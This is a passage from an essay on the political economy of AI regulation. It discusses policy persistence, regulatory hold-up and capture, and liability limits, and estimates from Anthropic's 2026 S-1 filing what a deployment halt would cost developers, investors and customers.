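Coate and Morris had subsidies and tariffs in mind, but permission to deploy AI without safety tests could work in a similar way. Developers would build data centres, train staff and design products on the assumption that the permission will continue. In this model, those investments add to resistance against a new rule only if the rule would make them much less valuable. A data centre is just as useful under a law that makes its owner publish test results, so the model gives little reason to expect growing resistance to such a law. There is more reason to expect it with a law that could halt training for a year, because a halt could leave data centres idle.

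The same reasoning can favour early rules. If a safety requirement comes first, developers hire testers and build secure facilities, so they have less to gain from repeal. This would make a bad early requirement last too. Coate and Morris use their model to explain how a temporary condition on a World Bank loan could change a country's policy permanently, because firms have adapted by the time the condition lapses. A testing requirement attached to government contracts for a few years might have a similar effect.

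They also show that officials may reject a policy that would benefit everyone in the short term because they know they won't be able to end it. For example, a regulator who would allow a two-year trial of a risky product may refuse it if they expect the trial to become permanent.

The result is fairly fragile. It depends on the assumption that only the firm lobbies, and if citizens organised too, the harmful policy would fail. Voters might also respond by electing officials who are less open to contributions. And if many firms benefit, each may leave the lobbying to the others, so too little gets done. An industry that grows by adding hundreds of small firms may therefore gain less power than one in which three firms become very large.

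### Firms that decline to prepare

A firm that expects a new rule can also refuse to prepare for it, in the hope of forcing the regulator to void the rule. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) examines this tactic for rules that work only if firms first make irreversible investments to reduce the cost of compliance.

Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, cite the US Clean Air Act of 1970, whose standards the government repeatedly delayed. In 1977, after companies claimed that the proposed standards would shut down factories, Congress weakened and postponed them. We can't tell from this outcome alone whether companies had held back on purpose or the standards were too difficult to meet in time.

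Suppose two developers each sell a product that is worth 25 a year to its customers but does 10 of damage a year unless the developer installs a safeguard. If neither has installed it by the deadline, the regulator can enforce the rule only by closing both, which would destroy 50 of value to prevent 20 of damage, so it grants an extension. But if one developer has installed the safeguard and can take over the other's customers, the regulator can enforce the rule with little loss of value. A developer that refuses to prepare therefore gets an extension only if the other refuses too.

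Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose breaking up such a united front by taxing a firm that hasn't invested and giving the money to a rival that has. No firm likes to subsidise its competitor, so both may invest. The scheme can work when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, but if they compete by undercutting each other on identical products, at most one of them invests. Gersbach and Glazer find that tradeable permits can solve the problem, while an emissions tax may not. A plausible reason is that a firm with spare permits can sell them to firms that did not prepare, and the fewer firms prepare, the more those permits are worth. Permits seem hard to apply to AI, because there is no unit for the danger of a model comparable to a tonne of sulphur dioxide, which is much the same whoever emits it.

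Breitscheidel and Gersbach assume that the government can't punish a firm for failing to invest, because a court couldn't verify whether it had. Their clearest example is research, where a firm can always claim that it tried. Safety research fits this description well. A law that requires developers to solve a technical problem within three years therefore encourages them to reach the deadline without a solution. Requiring them to install particular locks on particular servers avoids this problem, because an inspector can check whether the locks are there.

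Commercial dependency makes the tactic stronger. If each product in the example were worth only 5 to its customers, closing both would lose 10 in value and prevent 20 in damage, so the regulator would close them. A developer with few customers can't count on the government deciding that disrupting its business would do too much harm to risk.

There is some evidence that firms invest less in compliance when they doubt a rule will be enforced. *Waiting on the Courts* (2017) compares coal plants that had different chances of escaping regulation because of a legal challenge. Plants that were less likely to face the rule were less likely to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases and cost a lot up front. They were more likely to buy emissions permits or switch to lower-sulphur coal. These plants seem to have been cautious rather than bluffing to defeat the rule, because they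 were still cutting or paying for their emissions, in ways they could easily stop. So firms may invest less in complying with a rule they don't expect to last, even when none of them is trying to defeat it.

### Richer firms can pay for the harm they cause

Some effects of growth help the regulator, including one that matters when victims sue. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied parties that can't pay in full for the harm they cause. Lawyers call them judgment-proof because a court can't collect money they don't have.

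Suppose a product has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $200 million. A firm with $1 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $10 million. A firm with $50 billion can pay in full, so its expected liability is the whole $200 million. If a safeguard that removes the risk costs $60 million, only the richer firm saves money by buying it. A firm would need at least $6 billion for the safeguard to pay for itself.

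The kind of safeguard also matters (Dari Mattiacci, 2003). For example, a safeguard might cut the harm from an accident from $20 billion to $10 billion but leave the chance of one unchanged. The firm with $1 billion would gain nothing from this safeguard, because an accident would bankrupt it either way.

On this view, small developers most need a binding rule, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain them. A legislature doesn't have to wait until they are rich to impose one. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines laws that allow a party to engage in a risky activity only if it has enough assets or insurance. Shavell finds that without such a law, parties with too few assets engage in the activity too often and too carelessly. But the requirement can exclude some poorer parties whose activity would have been worthwhile. Insurance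 also improves care only when the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. It is much harder for an insurer to judge a developer's safety tests than to check whether a warehouse has sprinklers.

Growth in a firm's market value doesn't necessarily mean that it can pay for the harm it causes, either. Investors may value a developer at $50 billion because of profits they expect in ten years, and much of that value could vanish in the week of a disaster. A large firm can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Even real wealth isn't enough to cover extreme harms. If the 1 per cent chance were of $1 trillion in harm, a firm with $50 billion would face only a twentieth of the expected cost.

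### Cheaper compliance and useful rules

Growth also makes rules with fixed costs easier to afford. If a testing team costs $20 million a year, it takes a fifth of the revenue of a firm that earns $100 million and 0.2 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. But a rule that requires a human to review every thousandth conversation gets more expensive as users multiply, and so does a rule that suspends the product.

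A firm may oppose a rule just as strongly when compliance takes up a smaller share of its revenue. A firm deciding whether to lobby compares the cost of lobbying with the cost of the rule in dollars, and $20 million buys the same amount of lobbying whatever the firm's revenue. Revenue does affect whether a firm can survive the rule, since a fixed cost that would bankrupt a start-up may be minor for an established company.

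Large firms have a reason to support rules that burden their competitors, a tactic economists call raising rivals' costs. If a licensing law costs a leading developer $50 million a year but keeps out a competitor that would take $200 million of its profit, the developer should want the law. Callander expects firms that enter the market first to lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach. Later firms may then copy that approach to avoid becoming a target, and the industry may settle on whatever the first firms happened to try.

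Something like this happened to FM radio in the United States. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) describes how RCA, which dominated AM radio in the 1930s, told the communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM stations and early television. The regulator cited these fears, which nobody could test at the time, when it restricted FM. The public waited well over a decade for the better technology, and RCA was able to profit from it when it arrived.

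So growth may well make it easier to pass rules that burden newcomers and harder to pass rules that limit the leaders. The rules that pass may or may not prevent much harm. Tests required by law can be useful even if a developer supports the law, but that support is a reason to check which developers would fail them.

### Are a few large firms easier to supervise?

A regulator with thirty inspectors can send ten to each of three developers, but it can't inspect three hundred developers closely. Callander and Li argue that a regulator might also prefer fewer firms because it can believe more of what they say.

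In their model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology and knows less about it than the firms do. If there is only one firm, it recommends approval only when the new product would be better than its existing one. The regulator can follow its advice because that outcome suits them both. If rivals might win the new market, the established firm keeps quiet about good innovations that would displace it. The rivals have nothing to lose and recommend approval whenever they would win, whether or not the product is harmful, so the regulator learns nothing about its quality from their advice.

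As the number of firms grows, a regulator concerned mainly with avoiding harm approves less and less, even though the best available product keeps getting better. A regulator that approves by default becomes less likely to detect a harmful innovation as the number of firms grows.

I doubt that this carries over to the most worrying uses of AI. In the model, a firm's profit equals the quality of its product, and only low-quality products cause harm, so a monopolist never wants to sell a harmful one. But many fears about AI concern products that would sell well and hurt people other than the buyer, and a monopolist has as much reason as any other firm to keep quiet about those harms. Concentration also makes each firm harder to replace, so a regulator that can inspect a dominant developer thoroughly may still be unwilling to suspend it.

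### Callander's remedies and the risk of capture

Callander wants governments either to shield the regulator from the industry's political power or to shape the industry so that it gains less of that power. To shield the regulator, he mainly proposes an independent agency. In the United States, the Senate's filibuster means that most laws need 60 votes out of 100, so an industry that wants Congress to abolish an agency needs more than a bare majority. Creating the agency would usually require 60 votes too.

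He asks how finance would look today if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that regulates lending and other consumer finance, before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after. Nobody knows the answer. Banking was already a large and well-connected industry in 2000, and an agency founded then would have had to guess which loans would cause trouble.

An early agency may also fall to regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement come to serve the regulated industry. In the worked example, suppose a government believes its new agency has a 0.9 probability of stopping a harmful product, so it allows deployment and expects a value of 9.5. If the industry has captured the agency and the true probability is 0.3, the value is 6.5, and the government would have done better to wait. A weak agency that appears strong can therefore be worse than no agency,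 because the government may allow deployment when it would otherwise have waited.

Callander suggests that a new agency devoted to AI would be less prone to capture. It could instead be more prone, because officials who deal with only one industry depend on it for information and perhaps for their next job, whereas those at a broader agency hear from many industries with different interests. This dependence may be especially strong early on, when most people who understand the technology work for the firms. An agency created later could hire more independent experts, but it would face more lobbyists.

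*Law Proofing the Future* is much more pessimistic about agencies. It cites the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". It also warns of ossification, in which the procedures for changing a rule become so burdensome that officials stop updating it. It proposes relying instead on general laws about fraud, contracts and injury, which judges can apply to new technologies case by case. A developer would struggle to lobby hundreds of judges. But lawsuits restrain only firms that can pay the damages, so they are a poor alternative for very large harms.

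Callander more modestly proposes that the legislature decide in advance which existing agency has authority over AI. When several agencies overlap, firms and activists can seek out the friendliest one. Clear authority prevents this and takes few resources. But it also leaves the industry with only one agency to capture, and nobody else can act if that agency does nothing. The legislature might reduce this risk by giving one agency the lead and letting another step in if the first misses a deadline.

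The proposal to shape the industry is more ambitious. Callander would separate its richest parts from the parts that have many jobs and a message the public likes. For instance, a government might bar companies that train large models from selling applications built on them. The application companies might then lobby for strict rules on the model developers, to avoid being blamed for faults they can't fix. But if a rule threatened both groups, they could form an association and pool their resources. Separation could also leave each company with fewer assets, which brings back the judgment-proof problem. And a government would have to act early, because a powerful industry would resist being broken up at least as hard as it resists a safety test.

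Callander's two works also differ on the effects of competition. In 2025 he hoped for a competitive industry too divided to overwhelm the political system, and thought competing lobbyists might reveal useful information. Callander and Li had found that competition makes firms' advice less informative, and one remedy they studied was to protect the established firm from competition for a few years. That protection would give the firm time to acquire the kind of power that worries Callander. Separating model developers from application companies may avoid some of this conflict, since it need not increase the number of firms competing for the same market.

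### Evidence that would separate these forces

Counting AI laws wouldn't show whether the industry becomes harder to regulate as it grows, because it could accept twenty disclosure laws that are inexpensive to follow while blocking the one law that lets a regulator halt a product. A better test would record whether each proposal had penalties, whether it could stop deployment and whom it would burden. If Callander is right, proposals that restrict the largest firms should fail more often, or pass in weaker form, where the industry has more jobs, money and public support. To check this, researchers would need to compare places with similar knowledge of the harms. If large firms mainly want to raise rivals' costs, they should support rules with high fixed costs and oppose limits on size.

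Coate and Morris predict more specifically that policies last longer when firms have sunk more money into adapting to them. This is hard to test because popular policies both attract investment and last longer, so an effect of popularity could be mistaken for an effect of investment. Comparing measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed would help, since the two groups should have had similar support at the time. Cowen (2023), in *Persistence in policy*, drew attention to a paper by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff that uses close votes to measure how long policy choices persist. For AI, researchers could check whether narrowly passed measures survive more often when developers had to build something expensive to comply. This method would miss the bills that an industry keeps from reaching a vote, where its power may matter most.

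To estimate q, one would collect cases in which officials had good evidence that a product was harmful, and compare how often they managed to restrict it in industries of different sizes. The cases would have to include those in which officials didn't try, because regulators who expect to lose may never start, and counting only attempts would then overstate regulators' power.

Bluffing over compliance should be most common where a single firm's refusal could change the regulator's decision. Mere caution should be just as common among small firms without that influence. If the theory about liability is right, firms should spend more on preventing harm when they become able to pay for more of the harm they might cause, even without a new rule.

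## What would developers and investors lose if deployment were interrupted?

A regulator's chance of stopping a harmful product depends partly on how much money people would lose if the product were stopped. Outsiders can now estimate this loss for one frontier developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, using its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). US companies file an S-1 before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

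OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, filed its own listing papers confidentially in June and may list in 2027, according to CNBC reporting in Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). Until it publishes a prospectus, figures for its revenue and commitments are unaudited, and outsiders can't check the contracts behind them.

### What the $80.7 billion loss consists of

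Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Of that loss, $72.4 billion is a change in the value of convertible notes and related instruments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The size of the net loss is therefore not evidence that the company could not survive even a short pause in deployment.

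A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares in the borrowing company. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can exchange the loan for ten shares. If the share price rises from $10 to $30, those shares are worth $300, and the company may have to record a $200 loss even though it has paid out no money. Most of Anthropic's reported loss therefore reflects a rise in the company's value.

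Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the operating loss, which leaves out such changes, was $693 million for the half-year. Other items make up the remaining $7.7 billion or so. The newsletter thezvi put cash flow for the period at positive $3.9 billion.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. These quarterly accounts are unaudited.

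### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and some of its contracts last much longer. In April it agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years.

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed for only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver.

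An interruption costs a developer more when it can't cut its computing bill as its sales fall. Anthropic takes in a little over two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. Suppose a developer with a similar ratio takes in $100 million a month and spends $50 million on computing. If a regulator suspends half of its sales and it must still pay for all of its computing, it loses its entire $50 million surplus over computing costs. If it could cut its computing bill in half, it would still have a $25 million surplus.

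Anthropic has to predict demand a year or more in advance, but its customers' use changes very quickly. In September, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. In the third quarter, Anthropic had booked too little capacity, so it paid extra for more at short notice. A halt in deployment would leave it with more capacity than it needed.

### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

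In October, press totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differed by more than $300 billion because reporters counted different things. The lowest total covered only cloud contracts, under which Anthropic rents computers in other companies' data centres. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*, listed the components of a larger total, including more than $160 billion for chips from Broadcom and up to $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating. Anthropic did not publish its own total until November.

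| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, in IBTimes UK | Ten years of spending, from an earlier confidential draft |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn and Parekh | Cloud contracts, chip leases and deals under negotiation |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, in IBTimes UK | Commitments mixed with possible spending |
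| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Signed purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

Anthropic's total of $895.4 billion is the highest, even though it leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed amount, mostly for Google's chips. The cloud contracts and about $161 billion of Broadcom leases make up $636 billion of the total. Data centre leases and contracts signed in October probably account for much of the remaining amount, roughly $260 billion. Anthropic has begun leasing buildings for chips that it also leases, and some payments run until 2045.

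The table of obligations in the 2 November filing adds up to only $320.0 billion, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) points out. The total is probably this low because the table omits leases that have not started yet and deals signed after September.

The share that Anthropic can't cancel is harder to establish. Reuters reported that about 80 per cent of the $518 billion in the earlier draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which comes to about $414 billion. Applying the same percentage to $900.9 billion would be a guess, since the two totals cover different contracts. In a later draft, the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts, which Anthropic must pay for "regardless of actual usage", came to $252 billion. That is a reasonable minimum, and the true figure is probably much higher.

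At least one large item in the total is much less binding than it appears. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029 with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, but either company can end the agreements early. The earliest exit dates are in late April and late June 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). If Anthropic left as early as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 on.

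### A three-month halt

The SpaceXAI agreements are a good example because their terms are public. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put Anthropic's fee at $1.25 billion a month. The agreements have since been enlarged several times, and the fee will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

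If a regulator then stopped Anthropic from using these computers for three months, Anthropic would still owe 3 × $3.1 billion, or $9.3 billion. It couldn't avoid much of this by cancelling. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains that the initial terms run until January and March 2027, and after that each company must give 90 days' notice. Even if Anthropic gave notice on the first day of the halt, it would pay for almost all three months.

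After March, Anthropic could give notice at the start of a year-long halt and pay $9.3 billion under these agreements instead of $37.2 billion. But it would lose the computers and have to find others when the halt ended. The Amazon contract can't be ended this way, so its bills would continue throughout the halt.

Anthropic can afford $9.3 billion. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and has since raised about $105 billion for itself by selling shares. Its commitments due in the year to 30 September 2027 total $70.7 billion. On these figures, Anthropic could pay all of them from savings even if it sold nothing all year, and still have a lot left for salaries.

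The later years would be much harder. About half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That works out to roughly $117 billion a year from October 2027, compared with third-quarter sales of $68 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic committed to more computing than its current revenue can cover, and told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Collingridge's energy planners similarly built power stations for demand that didn't yet exist.

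### Delaying a model or withdrawing one

So far we have assumed that the regulator stops all deployment. Many proposed rules would only delay the release of the next model, for example until it passes a test, and the developer could keep selling its existing models.

At the third-quarter rate, withdrawing all of Anthropic's models for three months would cost it about $17 billion in revenue. The cost of delaying new models depends on how much of its growth comes from them. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a three-month delay stopped all growth for one quarter, and growth then resumed at the same pace, Anthropic would lose about $5.4 billion of revenue in that quarter and a similar amount in each later one. The estimate for the quarter of the delay is probably too high, because some growth comes from customers finding more uses for a model they already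 have.

A little evidence supports this. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a strong new OpenAI model and to users liking Anthropic's new models less than the previous ones. If so, a developer can spend a quarter with a relatively weak product and still increase its sales by nearly half. However, Anthropic was also short of computers, which may have limited sales regardless of the quality of its models.

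A halt to training would also free some computers to serve customers. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of the year and $2.4 billion on serving customers. IBTimes UK puts compute and infrastructure expenses at $8.9 billion, so the two sources evidently categorize spending differently, but research seems to be the larger part. If Anthropic had moved some research computers to serving customers in the third quarter, it could have bought less of the expensive short-term capacity. A brief halt to training might therefore have reduced its costs, though a long one would threaten the growth it needs to pay its bills.

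A delay does more damage to a developer if its rivals are not delayed too, because customers may go to a rival with a newer model. If a rule delays every developer by the same three months, none of them loses customers to the others. Regulators can therefore reduce the commercial cost of a delay, without shortening it, by applying it to all developers.

### Who else would lose money?

The share sale took place on 18 November, at $83 a share. Investors bought about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that goes to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion privately. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, which made it worth about $2 trillion.

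The half-trillion-dollar difference is more than fifty times the SpaceXAI bill for a three-month halt. Investors are paying for profits they expect many years from now, so a change in those expectations matters far more to them than a few months of idle computers. If a new law led them to expect 10% less profit, a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose $150 billion in value on the day the law passed, before it spent anything on compliance.

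That $150 billion is a fair indication of how hard shareholders might fight the law, but it would be a poor measure of the law's cost to society. Some of the lost profit might go to other companies, and some might have come from activities that harm people who own no shares.

Suppliers and lenders could also lose money. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. An unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the customer was Anthropic.

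Broadcom has guaranteed part of Anthropic's debts. Under a $63 billion deal described in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom makes up the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to reach the guaranteed $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom's largest possible loss is about $43 billion.

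During an industry-wide halt, the equipment would sell poorly because the most likely buyers would have no use for it. The chips in this deal are also harder than Nvidia's to lease to someone else, because fewer companies can use them.

A separate agreement lets Anthropic cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom. The interest rate is 9 per cent, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would add $1.7 billion a year in interest when an interruption had already reduced Anthropic's sales.

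### What Anthropic told investors about regulation and slowing down

Anthropic warned investors that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse them or let them act with too much autonomy. Of the legal risks Anthropic listed, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) highlights special taxes on AI and copyright disputes, which would cost the company money but leave its products on sale.

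Anthropic is less willing to slow down by itself than its public statements might suggest. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. But thezvi interprets the company's S-1 as saying that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research.

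On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may mean that Anthropic will hold back a model it considers unsafe but won't slow down models it considers safe. That would reconcile the two positions, but a company that needs to sell its models would still decide which of them are safe.

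If fear of competitors keeps Anthropic from slowing down, a binding rule for every developer would remove much of the obstacle. But Anthropic would still owe the payments due by 2030.

### Should share sales wait for legislation?

One could argue that governments should pass safety laws before they let AI developers sell shares to the public, because a public listing creates a great many shareholders, who would lose money in a pause and therefore resist it. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of its offering for ordinary investors. That is about $16 billion, enough for more than three million people to buy $5,000 worth each. Anthropic could also join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares on behalf of savers who may never have thought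 about AI. In Callander's terms, the industry would gain numbers and coverage.

When the law is passed also affects who bears the loss. If a law already lets a regulator halt unsafe models, investors account for that risk and pay less for their shares. If the law comes later, investors who paid the higher price lose money and have a grievance. They are in much the same position as the firm in Coate and Morris's model, which fights harder for a policy once it has spent money expecting it to last.

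But delaying the share sale would have left most of Anthropic's dependence in place. By June it had raised $141.1 billion from private investors. It also signed the $900.9 billion of contracts before the listing, so a law intended to precede the commercial pressure would have had to come before those contracts. Olson's reasoning also suggests that Amazon and Google, each with more than $100 billion at stake, are better placed to lobby than millions of people with $5,000 each.

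New shareholders in Anthropic have little direct control. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects. Shareholders who dislike a pause can sell, sue or lobby, but they can't take control from the founders by voting. But the founders and employees also own shares, so a falling price puts pressure on the people who make the decisions.

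The opposite view is that public investors might push for safety. The usual comparison is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and large listed companies to have an outside auditor examine the internal controls meant to prevent errors and fraud. Investors in an AI developer could demand something similar for safety, with auditors checking that the company tests its models, limits access to them and reports incidents.

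Some investors have a good reason to want deployment interrupted. Suppose a fund owns 5 per cent of a developer and 5 per cent of every other large company. If the developer releases a model that earns it $10 billion but does $30 billion of damage to the others, the fund gains $0.5 billion and loses $1.5 billion. An investor who owns only the developer's shares would want the release. But the founders, who have most of their wealth in one company, have more votes than all the funds together.

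The history of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that investors may not secure such controls without a law. Investors had good reason to want honest accounts before the law passed in 2002, and many lost their savings because they didn't get them. Accountants also had agreed standards for what correct accounts look like. AI safety has no equivalent, so an auditor might confirm that a developer followed its testing procedure but be unable to judge whether the procedure would catch a dangerous model.

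Going public has already produced some disclosure. Anthropic left the table of its contractual obligations blank in its first confidential draft, in five amendments to that draft and in the public filing of October. It filled the table in on 2 November and added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its voluntary safety policy's definition of dramatically faster AI-driven progress. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, can penalise a company for misleading investors about such matters. This is close to a binding duty to disclose risk, but it protects investors and covers risks to other people only where those risks might affect the company.

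Anthropic has already gone public, but OpenAI's listing may still be months away. A legislature that wanted investors to price in the possibility of a halt could still pass a law before OpenAI lists. A law on safety audits is less urgent, because shareholders have much less to lose from an audit than from a halt, and some may even ask for audits.

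## How dependent are users, customers and governments on deployed AI?

Most of Anthropic's business customers can stop paying with little or no notice, but this doesn't show whether they could manage without its models, since they may have no adequate alternative.

A firm's loss from a suspension depends on whether it relies on AI in general or is locked in to one supplier. Suppose one developer's model saves a firm 100 hours of work a month. A rival's model would save it 95 hours a month, and switching would take 20 hours. If a regulator suspends the first developer for three months, the firm can switch and lose 35 hours, 15 from using the slightly worse model and 20 from switching. If the regulator suspends every developer for three months, the firm loses 300 hours.

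If moving to another developer would take 400 hours, the firm would wait for the suspension to end and lose 300 hours, whether the suspension covered one developer or all of them. Lock-in therefore increases the loss from suspending one developer, but not the loss from suspending them all.

Developers and their customers want different things from a halt. A developer loses less if its rivals must halt too, but its customers then have no substitute.

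### Can customers change suppliers?

Records of what businesses use are better evidence of their dependence on AI than surveys by companies with a commercial interest. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed usage on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection, and on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

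By mid-2025, slightly more than half of firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, down from about three quarters two years earlier. Firms with several models weren't necessarily ready to rely on a second one, since most put more than 90 per cent of their usage on one model, although a substantial share used a second for at least 15 per cent. Demirer and colleagues think most of these firms were experimenting. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a firm with three models could easily have had only one supplier.

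OpenRouter's customers seem to switch between models more readily. An early study by Fradkin (2025) found that apps on the platform commonly used several models at once. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of its usage at some point in 2025. But OpenRouter appeals to people who want to switch, so it probably makes switching look easier than it is for most firms.

Market share can also change without anyone changing supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. Anthropic's customers seem to have simply upgraded. In August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share within a week, helped by low prices and free access in a popular coding app. Use of the other leading models changed little, so Grok's usage was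 mostly new.

Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025. The difficulty of switching could explain some of this, but so could differences in quality that benchmarks miss, or worries about privacy and customer support.

In *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of OpenRouter's data, a 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. This doesn't show that customers are locked in, because the more expensive models are often better. Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-source model, and find that a 10 per cent lower price goes with about 11 per cent more usage. Customers evidently switch when the product is identical, though some of the effect may come from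 OpenRouter's own software, which chooses hosts for them partly by price.

Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that leading models are close to interchangeable but that the products built around them are not, so a firm may find it easier to change models than products. A product accumulates a firm's documents, past conversations and working procedures, which the firm may be unable to transfer to another product. Employees learn to use that product and may also get worse at doing the work without AI. Changing suppliers would not fix that loss of skill, because it makes the firm dependent on AI in general.

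The extreme case would be an AI "digital worker" that works in every team and learns things nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur point to Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first product of this kind from a major developer. Their argument is a forecast based mostly on economic theory and the history of business software, but developers have a strong reason to make it come true, because competition pushes prices down towards costs when customers can leave freely. Kahn reports that Anthropic already offers businesses lower prices if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

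Narayanan and Kapur want portability rules, which would let customers take their data and settings to a rival, in place before lock-in builds up. Such rules would also help a safety regulator. In the example above, if a portability rule cut the time needed to switch suppliers from 400 hours to 20, the firm's loss if its supplier were suspended would fall from 300 hours to 35. The rule would not reduce the loss if a halt covered every supplier.

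### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. The sudden block made it possible to observe what people did without the product.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the effect of Italy's block on ChatGPT using data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days before the block with the four after it, and compared Italians with people in Austria, France and Spain, where ChatGPT remained available. If only the Italians' work changed, the block was the likely cause.

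Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in output. On an average day, about 23 per cent of users did some productive work on the site. The block's estimated effect was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from a relative fall of about 4 per cent to a relative rise of about 9 per cent. Results were similar when they measured how much people did instead of whether they did anything. The exception was the closing of issues, the reported bugs and other tasks on a project's list. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by about 0.5 percentage points, from an average of only 1.4 per cent.

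Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The effect then shrank. Perhaps ChatGPT had been giving them code with faults they couldn't recognise, or had just been distracting them.

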